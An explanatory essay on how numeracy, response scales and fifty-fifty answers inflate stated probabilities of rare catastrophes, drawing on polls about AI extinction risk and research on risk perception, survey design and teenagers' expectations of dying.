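# Numeracy, fifty-fifty answers and stated probabilities of rare catastrophes

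## What numeracy is and what a stated probability can mean

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, which for questions of risk are mainly percentages, fractions and probabilities. It matters in surveys about disasters because a respondent who gives the chance of a flood or a nuclear war has to turn a belief, perhaps a vague one, into a figure. That figure, the stated probability, can differ from the belief behind it. People can overstate the chance of a rare event by a much larger factor than that of a common one. Someone who believes an event has a one-in-a-million chance overstates it by a factor of 10,000 by writing 1%, while someone who thinks an event is as likely as not can overstate its chance by at most a factor of two. In recent years pollsters and researchers have asked both the public and experts how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction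 or a comparable catastrophe, which may be one of these rare events. Individual answers range from well under 1% to above 90%.

One of those answers came from Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. She gave it on The New York Times' technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023). Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get useful forecasts out of people, retold the exchange in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In his paraphrase, the interviewer asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean toward lower risk. When asked whether she meant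 zero, she said it was not zero, but maybe 15%.

Fifteen per cent is about one in seven, slightly less than the chance of rolling a six. If Khan meant it as a belief, she thought extinction was about as likely as that roll, which is hard to describe as optimism. She may instead have been expressing a mood, using 15% to mean "low, and I'd rather not dwell on it". Or she may have been guessing, and gave the first smallish number that came to mind on a scale up to 100. Karger takes the remark as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about rare events. (A person is calibrated if the things they call 15% likely happen about 15% of the time.) He suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000.

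He may well be right about people in general, but Khan's reply is weak evidence for it. Karger describes her as "not at all concerned", which is stronger than what he reports her saying. Someone who had been hearing figures of 50% could sincerely call 15% optimistic, and without a follow-up question we can't tell whether Khan meant it that way.

### How researchers measure numeracy

Most numeracy tests are short quizzes. The oldest one still in wide use has three items, which Schwartz and colleagues wrote in 1997 for a study of how women understand the benefit of mammography. In the sample item in UBC Sauder's *Numeracy*, test-takers say how many heads they would expect in 1,000 flips of a fair coin. In 2001 Lipkus and colleagues kept the three items, with a die in place of the coin, and added eight about the risk of disease. For *Health numeracy in Japan* (2012), Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues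 gave 300 Japanese adults a translation of the longer test and compared the results with the original American ones. The first three rows below are Schwartz items and the rest are Lipkus additions.

| Task | Answer | Correct, US (%) | Correct, Japan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers in 1,000 rolls of a fair die | 500 | 55 | 85 |
| Winners among 1,000 ticket holders, each with a 1% chance | 10 | 60 | 82 |
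| A 1 in 1,000 chance as a percentage | 0.1% | 21 | 73 |
| The largest risk among 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 78 | 95 |
| A 20 in 100 chance as a percentage | 20% | 70 | 93 |
| People infected out of 10,000, at a chance of 0.0005 each | 5 | 49 | 69 |

*Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) describes the Americans in the table as well-educated adults of 40 and over in North Carolina, yet only about one in five could write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. This question was also among the hardest in Japan, where more than a quarter of a generally strong sample missed it.

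The two tests are too easy to distinguish good from very good numeracy among people with a university education. Cokely and colleagues gave both to 300 people in Berlin, most of them current or former students, and the median score was 3 out of 3 on the Schwartz items and 10 out of 11 on the Lipkus test. Their replacement, the Berlin Numeracy Test, has four harder questions. In one, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, and 20% of the red ones but only 5% of the others are poisonous. The question is how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red. Out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous, so the answer is 50%. Another question is how likely a randomly drawn man in a small town is to sing in the choir, given that 100 of the town's men are in it and 300 are not (25%). The Berlin participants averaged 1.6 correct out of 4. Many people in the general public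 would score zero on the Berlin test, so *How People Understand Risk Matrices* combined it with the Schwartz items and one of the easy Lipkus ones.

These tests measure something narrower than mathematical ability. Cokely and colleagues call it statistical numeracy, meaning skill at operations such as comparing and converting probabilities and proportions. They treat it as one ingredient of risk literacy, the ability to interpret information about risk accurately and act on it. The smallest chance in any of the items above is 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is well above the range that matters for extinction. The tests don't require people to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million, so a perfect score is only modest evidence that a person can.

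The largest set of population figures comes from a single, much easier question in the 2019 World Risk Poll. Gallup interviewers asked 153,165 people in 141 countries whether 10% is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. Bruine de Bruin and Slovic (2021), in *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world*, counted a wrong answer or no answer as low numeracy. By that standard, 32% of people in high-income countries had low numeracy, compared with 58% in upper-middle-income, 73% in lower-middle-income and 76% in low-income countries. The odds of failing were about four times as high for people with no more than an elementary school education as for college graduates. These rates are probably too low, since a person who guesses among three options is right a third of the time.

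American figures on slightly harder tasks look similar or worse. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) cites a national survey in which a quarter of the population could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is the largest risk. Some 40% could not work out 1% of 1,000, and about 75% could not convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. Germans did better on that last task, but only 46% got it right, according to *Collective Statistical Illiteracy*. Trevena and colleagues note that people may have trouble with the decimal point rather than with understanding the risk. This distinction makes little difference to a pollster, because a respondent who thinks "one in a thousand" still has to place the decimal point to fill in a box marked "%".

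### Some vocabulary for small chances

Uncertainty comes in two kinds, and most real questions mix them. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with Mozart's birth year and a pair of dice. The birth year is a settled fact, so anyone unsure of it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The dice involve chance, or aleatory uncertainty, and even a perfectly informed person can only say that a total of 7 has a probability of 6 in 36. The uncertainty in a question about AI and extinction is heavily epistemic, because there is no set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and people disagree about how the technology works and where it is going.

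People can state a probability as a percentage or as odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one part for and four parts against. Statisticians often take the logarithm of the odds, because rare events are all crowded near zero on the percentage scale. In base ten, a 50% chance has log odds of 0, a 1% chance about −2 and a 0.01% chance about −4. Moving from 50% to 51% barely changes the log odds, while moving from 0.01% to 1.01%, also one percentage point, raises them by about two.

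For small probabilities, each of those units corresponds to one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. For example, 3% and 0.3% differ by one order of magnitude but only 2.7 percentage points. The right comparison depends on the purpose. As Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, a cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the damage, so a tenfold gap in the probability becomes a tenfold gap in the expected loss. A policymaker who wants to bring the total risk under 5% cares more about percentage points.

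The choice of average also matters a great deal. Suppose nine people put a risk at one in a million and a tenth answers 50%. The mean is about 5%, but the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order, is one in a million. Either could appear in a headline, and they differ by a factor of 50,000 because of one respondent.

### Where a high answer can come from

A respondent who states a high probability may believe it, but there are at least three ways to arrive at a high number without believing it, and they call for different remedies.

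Low numeracy can make people misstate a probability when they convert a belief into a number, even though the belief itself hasn't changed. For example, someone who believes the chance of a disaster is about one in a thousand may have to answer in per cent. The correct answer is 0.1%, so writing 1% overstates their belief tenfold, and writing 10% overstates it a hundredfold. Neither figure looks strange.

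A respondent may also be able to do the arithmetic but have no settled view. Because the survey requires a number, they give one that means "I have no idea". Soll and colleagues found a related difficulty in three experiments that asked people to divide 100% of probability among ranges of possible values for everyday quantities such as commuting times. Participants' answers were about as spread out as the real distributions, but they didn't know where those distributions lay, so well-calibrated answers would have been wider. They were aware of their own ignorance but had no good way of putting it into the figures. The result doesn't apply directly to extinction, which is a yes-or-no event with no range to widen. The difficulty of expressing ignorance as a probability plausibly does carry over, and many people seem to resolve it by saying 50%, which appears in surveys more often than the answers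 around it would suggest.

As a figure for complete ignorance, 50% becomes hard to defend when a survey asks about several causes of extinction. If a person gives 50% each to extinction by AI, by nuclear war and by an engineered pandemic, the answers add up to 150%. The total cannot exceed 100%, because humanity can go extinct only once.

The response scale can also raise the probability people state. If a survey accepts only whole percentages from 0 to 100, a respondent who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 has to choose between 0, which means the event is impossible, and 1%, which is a thousand times too high. Rounding makes this worse, since many people answer only in multiples of five or ten. Even when people can write any number, few think of writing 0.001% unless something in the question suggests that such small numbers are sensible answers. Karger describes a public survey in which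 the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell by almost six orders of magnitude, from 2% to one in 30 million, when the question was asked differently.

High numeracy protects a respondent against the first of these problems but much less against the others. Someone who knows that 0.1% is 1 in 1,000 may still not know how likely an AI catastrophe is, and can't answer 0.1% if the scale doesn't include it. Trevena and colleagues point out that even highly numerate people misread awkward formats, such as two risks with different denominators or a percentage that doesn't make clear whom it refers to.

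In the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, who regularly discusses catastrophic risks with researchers, for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was lower than one in a million. He then mentioned that the figure for lightning is on the order of one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and moved to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure, which he gave as around one in 50,000. The lightning figure alone raised her estimate by more than a factor of ten, so such prompts don't only push estimates down. This is one person's answer to one question, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether such prompts improve answers on average.

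Stings have a known death rate, so we could tell that her second answer was better, but extinction has no known rate. Karger gives the example of a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none of them happens, and the person who said 1% and the person who said one in a million can both claim to have been right. He overstates this slightly. If someone had put 1% on each of 300 independent events and none occurred, that would count against them, because with a true chance of 1% that would happen only about one time in twenty. But distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion would take millions of events, and there is no series of human extinctions to count.

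So the outcome doesn't show which part of a stated probability is belief. Karger concedes that he doesn't know whether his own results were "driven by choices of elicitation or true beliefs", where elicitation means the way a researcher asks for the number. The same doubt applies to all the published figures on AI. It is unclear how much of their spread, among the public and among experts, comes from real disagreement about the risk and how much from reporting error, meaning any gap between what people believe and the number they state. Researchers can investigate this indirectly by asking similar people the same question on different scales, comparing more and less numerate respondents, and checking whether the numbers people choose look like estimates at all.

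## Models of how small probabilities become large answers

A group of people can give a high average probability for a disaster that none of them thinks is likely. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations, most with a formula simple enough to work through by hand. In one, a minority of respondents raise the average by giving inflated answers, while in the others nearly everyone's answer moves towards the middle of the scale. The median is therefore a fairly safe summary of a poll about AI if only a minority give inflated answers, but a poor one if almost everyone does.

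### A minority who answer 50%

Suppose 80% of a sample put the chance of a disaster at 1%, and the other 20% have no view and answer fifty-fifty. The mean is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, more than ten times the estimate given by those with a view, while the median is 1%.

In a real survey the other answers vary, so the median moves too. If a fifth of respondents answer 50% and everyone else answers lower, the median of the whole sample is the 62.5th percentile (50/80) of the other answers. How far the median moves depends on how spread out those answers are. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, with a third of them in each factor of ten. Their own median is 0.32% and their mean is 1.4%. Adding the 50% answers more than doubles the median, to 0.75%, and raises the mean almost eightfold, to 11.2%.

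The same arithmetic limits how far a new response scale can lower the median by changing the answers of people without a view. If they switch from 50% to some tiny number, they move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the median drops to the 37.5th percentile of the other answers. In the example it falls from 0.75% to 0.13%, less than a factor of six. In the public survey that Karger described, the median fell by almost six orders of magnitude. A fifth of the sample changing their answers can't produce a drop that large unless the middle quarter of the other answers spans almost six orders of magnitude.

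In *Some notes on probability judgement*, Navarro (2025) used a mixture of this kind to explain a result from a YouGov poll, which asked Americans to guess what percentage of adults belong to each of 43 groups. The average guess for transgender people was 21%, against a true figure of 0.6%. Navarro rounded the true figure to 1% and simulated a population in which half the people know the right answer and the other half pick a number at random between 0 and 100. Random picks average 50%, so the mean guess is 25.5%, not far from the 21% in the poll.

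Navarro calls this model too silly to be real, and the medians support her. If half the respondents had known the answer, the median would have been about 1%, but it was 12%. Wild guesses by some respondents could explain most of the mean, but something else must have raised the typical answer. She also points out that people in such surveys rarely mean their numbers literally. Even an answer of 20% may mean "I don't know, but I think it's small", so a pollster who removed only the 50% answers would still leave answers like that in the data.

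### Noise near zero

Random mistakes can inflate everyone's answers to a question about a rare event, because near zero there is much more room to err upwards than downwards. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, built a model on this. They assume that a person estimates a probability by searching memory and counting the share of episodes that contain the event. The counting follows the rules of probability, but each time the person checks an episode there is a small chance, *d*, of misreading it, so that a "no" counts as a "yes" or the reverse. If the true share is *p*, the average answer is

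(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.

When *p* is 50%, misreadings in the two directions cancel. When *p* is near zero, almost every episode is a "no", so nearly all the misreadings add to the count. With *d* = 0.05, an event of almost zero probability gets an average answer of about 5%. Rare events also get nearly the same average answer as one another, with 5.09% for a probability of one in 1,000 and 5.0001% for one in a million.

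The median answer would be about as inflated as the mean. Costello and Watts derive a variance of *d*(1 − *d*)/*m* for a memory of *m* episodes. With 100 episodes and the same *d*, the standard deviation is about two percentage points, so most people would answer between 1% and 9%. Some people may misread more often than others, and they would give higher answers about rare events and lower ones about near-certainties.

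The model implies that asking about dangers one at a time inflates their total probability, because each question adds its own *d*. For *n* mutually exclusive events, the separate answers add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more, on average, than the answer to a single question about "any of these". With five such causes of extinction and *d* = 0.05, the difference would be 20 percentage points.

Earlier researchers had also attributed this kind of bias to noise. Costello and Watts added a test that combines people's answers so that the noise should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. In two experiments the combination averaged close to zero even though the individual estimates were biased, which there would be no reason to expect if people were just following rules of thumb. This is good evidence for noise in judgements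 about everyday events. It is weaker evidence about judgements of extinction, because nobody has past episodes of extinction to recall and count, although Costello and Watts stress that faulty recall is only one possible source of noise.

### A correction for small samples

The Bayesian sampler, a model by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, produces exactly the same averages for a different reason. In this model, people recall or imagine a small number of cases, *N*, and read them correctly, but answer as if they had also seen *b* extra cases with the event and *b* without it. If the event occurs in *S* of the *N* cases, the answer is (*S* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*). For example, someone who draws one red ball from an urn of unknown contents shouldn't conclude that all the balls are red. With *b* = 1, their answer for the probability of drawing red is 2/3.

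The average answer is again (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, where *d* is now *b*/(*N* + 2*b*). The 5% answer that counts as a mistake in the noise model is a sensible precaution in this one, because a few cases without a disaster don't show that the chance is zero.

Since the two models predict the same average answers, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, looked at how much a person's answers vary when asked the same question again. If an event never turns up in someone's samples, the answers still vary under the noise model, because occasional misreadings produce a "yes". Under the Bayesian sampler, the count is always zero and the correction is always the same, so the person gives the same answer above zero each time. If *M* is a person's mean answer, the noise model predicts a variance of *M*(1 − *M*)/*N*, and the Bayesian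 sampler predicts that amount minus *d*(1 − *d*)/*N*. A straight line fitted to the variances plotted against *M*(1 − *M*) should therefore have an intercept of zero under the noise model and a negative one under the sampler.

Sundh and colleagues applied this test to four experiments in which participants answered each question three times. Three experiments were about the weather on a random day in England, and the fourth was about one-off future events such as an early UK general election. The intercept was negative in all four experiments. It was statistically significant for only 76 of the 323 participants individually, but the researchers had expected this from simulations with so few repetitions. The result favours the Bayesian sampler, though some misreading may also occur.

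The fitted sample sizes were only about 3 to 7 cases, and *d* was between 0.04 and 0.08. A person with those values of *d* would answer 4% to 8% for an event that never came to mind. With *b* at 0.3, close to the fitted values, a person would have to imagine about 300,000 cases to answer one in a million. People who do give such answers presumably reach them another way, such as by calculation or by comparison with a known death rate. As they stand, neither the noise model nor the sampler explains why the same person would answer differently in per cent and as "one in X", since the inflation happens before the person picks a format.

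### Shrinkage towards a default

The noise model and the sampler both put a floor under people's answers. Shrinkage in log odds has no floor, though it still enlarges small probabilities by large factors. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, start from two findings in the psychology of proportions. People seem to handle proportions as odds on a logarithmic scale, and when they are unsure they mix what they know with a prior expectation of what proportions are usually like. If γ is the weight on their own information, then

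log odds of the answer = γ × log odds of the belief + (1 − γ) × log odds of the default.

With a default of 50%, the last term is zero and the formula multiplies the log odds by γ. Suppose γ is one half. A belief of 1 in 10,000 has log odds of about −4 in base ten, and halving that gives −2, or an answer of about 1%. A belief of one in a million becomes an answer of about one in 1,000, and a belief of 1% becomes about 9%. This person overstates the smallest chance a thousandfold but still ranks the three correctly and gives clearly different answers for each.

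Shrinkage can be reasonable. Landy and colleagues give the example of Cambodian Americans, who make up about 0.07% of the US population. Someone who has hardly met any might infer a very small share, but most groups that people hear about are larger than that, so adjusting the estimate upwards makes sense. Halving the log odds would raise 0.07% to about 2.6%.

Landy and colleagues tested the idea by reanalysing two international surveys, one of 11,527 people in 14 countries and the other of 38,339 people in 20 European countries. Respondents had estimated the size of groups such as immigrants, Muslims, Christians and people over 65. They overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones on 95 of 98 items in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second. Landy and colleagues then used the formula to predict what people would answer if they knew the true figures but shrank them toward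 a middle value. The survey answers typically differed from the true figures by 17 percentage points in the first survey and 9 in the second, but from these predictions by 6 and 5.

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that people know the true figures. Landy and colleagues chose γ and the default to fit the same data, and they compared the curve with national averages. An average can move towards the middle because everyone's estimate shifts a little that way or because some people guess wildly. Landy and colleagues also say that other models would produce much the same pattern.

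The YouGov figures suggest that some people shrink their answers toward 50% and others guess wildly. Halving the log odds of 1% gives 9%, which is a little below the median guess of 12% for transgender people but far below the mean of 21%. Navarro's mixture comes close to the mean but misses the median. A model in which most people shrink their answers and a minority guess wildly would fit both numbers better than either model alone.

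These models also imply that a high estimate need not be a sign of fear. People in every country in the 14-nation survey overestimated their country's immigrant population, in some countries by a factor of eight, and many commentators had attributed such errors to fear. But after allowing for shrinkage, most countries' estimates were lower than the model predicted for a group of that size. Navarro fitted a line to the answers for all the groups in the YouGov data. It predicted a guess of about 30% for transgender people, so people's actual guess of 21% was more accurate than usual. Gun ownership was an exception. The true figure was 32% and the line predicted a guess of 43%, but people guessed 54%. By the same reasoning, a high average for extinction from AI is not enough to show that people are especially afraid of AI. One would have to compare it with their answers about other events of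 similar probability.

Psychologists still disagree about the stage at which people inflate small proportions. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes the inflation to uncertainty when people turn what they know into a number. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) objects that rare things attract attention and stick in the memory, so people perceive too many of them before anyone asks for a figure. The effect doesn't depend on social groups. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) notes that observers also overestimate the share of a few blue marbles among many red ones.

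It matters to pollsters where the inflation happens. If it happens while people are answering, it is reporting error. If it happens in perception or memory, people sincerely believe the inflated number, and improving the question will not remove the inflation.

Shrinkage can explain why the response scale would matter, if the default depends on the scale. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 and shrinks halfway towards 50% will say 1%. If a different scale made one in a million look like a typical answer, the same person would say 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. So a scale that produces smaller numbers isn't necessarily closer to what people believe.

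### Being unsure of one's own answer

Shrinkage should be strongest in people who doubt their own answers, and Enke and Graeber (2023) measured that doubt directly in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. They use the term to mean not knowing whether one's answer is the best possible given the available information, which is different from not knowing what will happen.

In their model, the average answer is λ × (considered answer) + (1 − λ) × (default), where λ falls as people become less sure. With λ = 0.8, a default of 50% and a considered answer of 1%, the result is 10.8%. The mixture gives the same figure, but here every respondent says about 10.8%, so the median is as high as the mean.

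Enke and Graeber ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, a computer picked one of two bags of red and blue balls, with known odds, and drew one or more balls from it. Participants knew what each bag contained and stated the probability that the computer had picked bag A, a question with a correct answer. They then stated how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of theirs. Other participants valued lotteries, and all of them estimated the chance that an investment in the US stock market would be worth less than a given amount a year later.

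Participants reported some uncertainty in 83% of their lottery valuations, 93% of their answers about the bags and 97% of their stock market forecasts. The more uncertain they were, the less their answers changed when the probability changed. Among people who were completely certain about the bags, a rise of 10 points in the correct probability raised the average answer by 7.1 points. At 50% uncertainty, it raised the average answer by only about 5 points. For lotteries, the response fell from 7.3 points to about 4 with the same increase in uncertainty.

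The first figure means doubt explains only part of the flattening, since participants who were certain should have moved the full 10 points. The median answer among the more certain half was fairly close to the correct one, so a minority with large errors may account for much of the rest.

People who are unsure might differ from others in many ways, so Enke and Graeber also made the tasks harder for some participants by replacing plain percentages with expressions such as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. Reported uncertainty rose by 45% for lotteries and 48% for the bags, and answers moved further towards the middle. This is the best evidence here that difficulty itself causes the compression. It also suggests that a survey question with awkward numbers could raise the stated probability of a rare event without changing anyone's opinion.

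The model is less clear about the default. Enke and Graeber estimated it at 52% for the bags and 40% to 43% for lotteries. With two bags, 50% is the obvious starting point, but nobody knows what people start from when the question is about extinction. One suggestion is that they divide 100% equally among the possibilities, which would put the default at 10% with ten bags. Enke and Graeber included tests of the default's location in their causal evidence in a 2019 working paper, but in the published article they call the results of increasing the number of possibilities from two to ten "mixed".

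In a column for general readers, Enke and Graeber describe how Barack Obama responded in April 2011 after intelligence officers told him that the chance of Osama bin Laden being in a compound in Pakistan was anywhere from 30% to 95%. He said, "This is 50:50." Enke and Graeber take this to mean "I don't know", but we can't tell from one answer whether he meant that or was giving a fair, if cautious, summary of a very wide range.

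### What the models predict and where they overlap

The table shows what a survey would find if every respondent had the same belief. Each cell gives the mean, then the median, using the parameters from the examples above.

| Mechanism | Belief: 1 in 100 | Belief: 1 in 10,000 | Belief: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% answer 50%, the rest state their belief | 10.8% / 1% | 10.0% / 0.01% | 10.0% / 0.0001% |
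| Noise or Bayesian sampler, *d* = 0.05 | 5.9% / about 6% | 5.0% / about 5% | 5.0% / about 5% |
| Log odds halved | 9.1% / 9.1% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 50% | 10.8% / 10.8% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 10.0% |

A researcher who has only the means can't distinguish between the mixture, the noise model, the Bayesian sampler and cognitive uncertainty, because all four move the average some fraction of the way to 50%. In the noise model that fraction is 2*d*, so raising *d* to 0.1 would give the same means as the mixture. Log-odds shrinkage follows a different curve, but the difference is hard to see above 1%, and almost all the experiments used probabilities in that range. The lotteries, for example, had chances between 1% and 99%. The models differ most for much rarer events, which are the ones that matter for extinction and have the least data.

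Individual answers are more informative, because a mixture leaves a spike at 50% while the other models shift most of the answers. Even then, Enke and Graeber can't distinguish someone who always moves a fifth of the way to the default from someone who picks a number at random a fifth of the time. Their formula fits the average answer in both cases, and they accept either interpretation. Polls about AI almost never ask the same person several times, but doing so would help, because someone who always moves towards the default would give similar answers each time and someone who sometimes picks at random would not.

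In all of the models, low numeracy could raise the stated probability of a rare event. Less numerate people might say 50% more often, make more errors or rely more heavily on a default. A survey finding that they give higher probabilities for disasters therefore wouldn't show which mechanism is responsible. Asking about rare good luck as well could help test whether pessimism explains the difference. If less numerate people were just more pessimistic, they would give lower chances of winning a lottery, whereas all of the models predict that they would give higher ones. Numeracy and doubt may also be separate problems. Enke and Graeber found that cognitive uncertainty had little relation to having a college degree or to scores on a reasoning test, although they didn't test numeracy itself.

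### Why people can overstate a risk and still ignore it

People who overstate the probability of rare events when asked for a number often behave as if those events were less likely than they are, mostly when they learn the odds from experience instead of being told them. Barron and Yechiam found both patterns in the same people in 2009. Participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20 points, which has the same expected loss. They estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25%, which would make the gamble clearly worse, but they still took it most of the time.

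Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the task in three experiments with 412 people and offered an explanation. Most participants thought the losses followed a pattern. They considered another large loss unlikely just after one had occurred, and increasingly likely over the next several rounds. They gambled when they felt safe, which was most of the time, and 83% of them gambled less often in rounds where they had given a higher probability. So their choices broadly matched their beliefs from round to round, although the averages seemed to contradict each other. The stated probabilities varied widely, and since they had more room to rise than to fall, they averaged more than 15%.

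At the end of the last two experiments, Szollosi and colleagues asked participants how many large losses they had seen. The average answer was about 15, and the true number was 18. People who had overstated the risk round by round remembered slightly too few losses, so they hadn't memorized an inflated frequency. Paying them for accurate estimates also brought the stated probabilities closer to 15%.

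Small samples offer another explanation. Someone who judges a 1% risk from five remembered cases will recall no disaster about 95% of the time. If they act on those cases alone, they will ignore the risk. If they have to state a probability, a correction like the one in the Bayesian sampler would turn the same five cases into an answer of about 5%. This combination is a conjecture that Sundh and colleagues didn't test. Enke and Graeber say it isn't obvious that cognitive uncertainty can account for choices from experience.

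Everyone alive has experienced only years in which humanity survived. A person could therefore honestly tell a pollster that extinction has a 5% or 10% chance and still live as though the chance were zero. People sometimes neglect even risks they sincerely believe in, so a respondent's calm doesn't prove that the number was a reporting error.

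## Evidence that "fifty per cent" often means "I don't know"

If some people answer 50% because they have no idea, a survey about an unlikely event should show a peak at 50%. Several surveys in the 1990s showed such a peak in answers about the chance of events such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. Rounding can't explain the peak if people know that the event is rare. Someone who believes the chance is 3% might round it to 5% or to 0, but not to 50%.

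### Changing the question

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, used two studies to test whether the peak at 50 depended on the response scale. The peak appeared in the open-ended format, where people could give any number from 0 to 100 without seeing a scale, but vanished when they were shown a scale with explicit response options. People who thought an event was as likely as not could have said so in either format, so most of the fifties that disappeared probably didn't express that belief. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that the open-ended format leads some people to answer "50" the way they would say "fifty-fifty" in conversation, to mean that they have no idea.

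The experiments are less informative about what those people did believe. Someone with no view still has to choose a number on the other scale, so the peak may simply have spread out into answers that look more like estimates. Visual scales, which *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) tested as a remedy, have the same problem.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what affects the excess of 50s in a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about the chance for one individual. A plausible reason is that a question about an individual brings to mind two outcomes, harm or no harm, while a percentage brings to mind a group to divide up. Children, less educated adults and less numerate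 respondents said 50 more often. People also said it more often about events they felt they had little control over.

A question about human extinction has most of the features that raise the excess of "fifty per cent" answers. It concerns a single event that either happens or doesn't, and few people feel they have any control over it. Pollsters also can't easily use the wording that reduced the fifties, which asks what percentage of a population will experience an event, because there is only one humanity.

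Interviews show more directly how people arrive at the number. *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2017) describes adolescents who thought aloud while answering such questions. One reasoned that a person could or could not get HIV from having sex and concluded, "So, I guess it's up in the air (...) a fifty-fifty chance". Another said, "I don't know, fifty-fifty, cause there's always that possibility", and mentioned that a condom might break. The first speaker counted two outcomes and gave each half the probability. The second thought of a way infection could happen, which justifies an answer above zero but gives little support for 50%.

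### Teenagers' chances of dying soon

Fifty-fifty answers caused trouble in the 1997 National Longitudinal Study of Youth, a US survey that follows the same young people over many years. The economist Charles Manski wanted it to ask teenagers for the percent chance of events in their future. The survey's directors thought young people couldn't answer such questions and preferred phrases like "very likely". They included Manski's questions after Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin helped write them and tested the wording on adolescents.

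In *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events*, Fischhoff, Parker and colleagues (2000) analysed 3,544 teenagers' answers to 17 of the questions, about events ranging from catching flu to dying within a year. Most answers were realistic. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff later compared the teenagers' expectations with what happened to them. On average, the teenagers were roughly right about their chances of getting a high-school diploma by age 20 and of being arrested in the next year. Those who had given an event a higher probability were more likely to report it later, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.64.

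But the same teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at 18% on average, and by age 20 at 20%. Their true risk was below 0.1% a year. Fischhoff, Parker and colleagues assumed the teenagers believed these numbers, and suggested that some take risks because they expect to die young whatever they do.

The later review puts more weight on reporting error. Both questions about dying drew a substantial excess of fifties, which pulled the means up to about 20%, while the medians were about 10%. But the fifties can't be the whole explanation. If a quarter of the teenagers answered fifty-fifty about the next year, the other three-quarters would still have averaged about 7%, more than 70 times the true risk.

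Some of what remains looks like carelessness. A person can't be more likely to die within one year than within the next four, yet when a teenager's answers for the two periods differed, the answer for the longer period was larger in only two-thirds of cases. Some of it also seems to reflect real worry, since Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff report that teenagers who gave higher chances of dying were more concerned about their health and safety and took more risks, both at the time and as young adults. Answers can therefore be a hundred times too high and still indicate which teenagers are more worried.

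Critics of probability questions seized on the answers about dying, and the survey dropped the whole set of questions for its next few waves. It later brought back all but the ones about dying.

Older Americans seem to do much better. In the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a survey of Americans over 50, the average stated chance of living to 75 or 85 was close to the figures in life tables. But this comparison makes their answers look more accurate than they are, because the true chance of reaching such an age is often somewhere in the middle of the scale, where a fifty-fifty answer does not distort the average much. The economist Adeline Delavande and her colleagues questioned 3,000 adults in Malawi, who also gave chances of dying that were much higher than the actual rates, although their answers about HIV were generally consistent with one another.

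### Asking people what they meant

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people in a Dutch survey panel to judge the probability of living or dying in the next ten years. Each person then said whether the number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another number.

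Less numerate and less educated people again gave more fifties, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that this link was mediated by "don't know". These people seem to have said 50% more often because they more often had no estimate, rather than because they converted an estimate badly. But the analysis relies on correlations, so a third factor, such as lack of interest in the survey, could explain all of them.

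The answers that people had marked as "don't know" were also worse predictions. They were less closely related to age, illness and visits to medical specialists, all of which ought to be related to a person's chance of dying.

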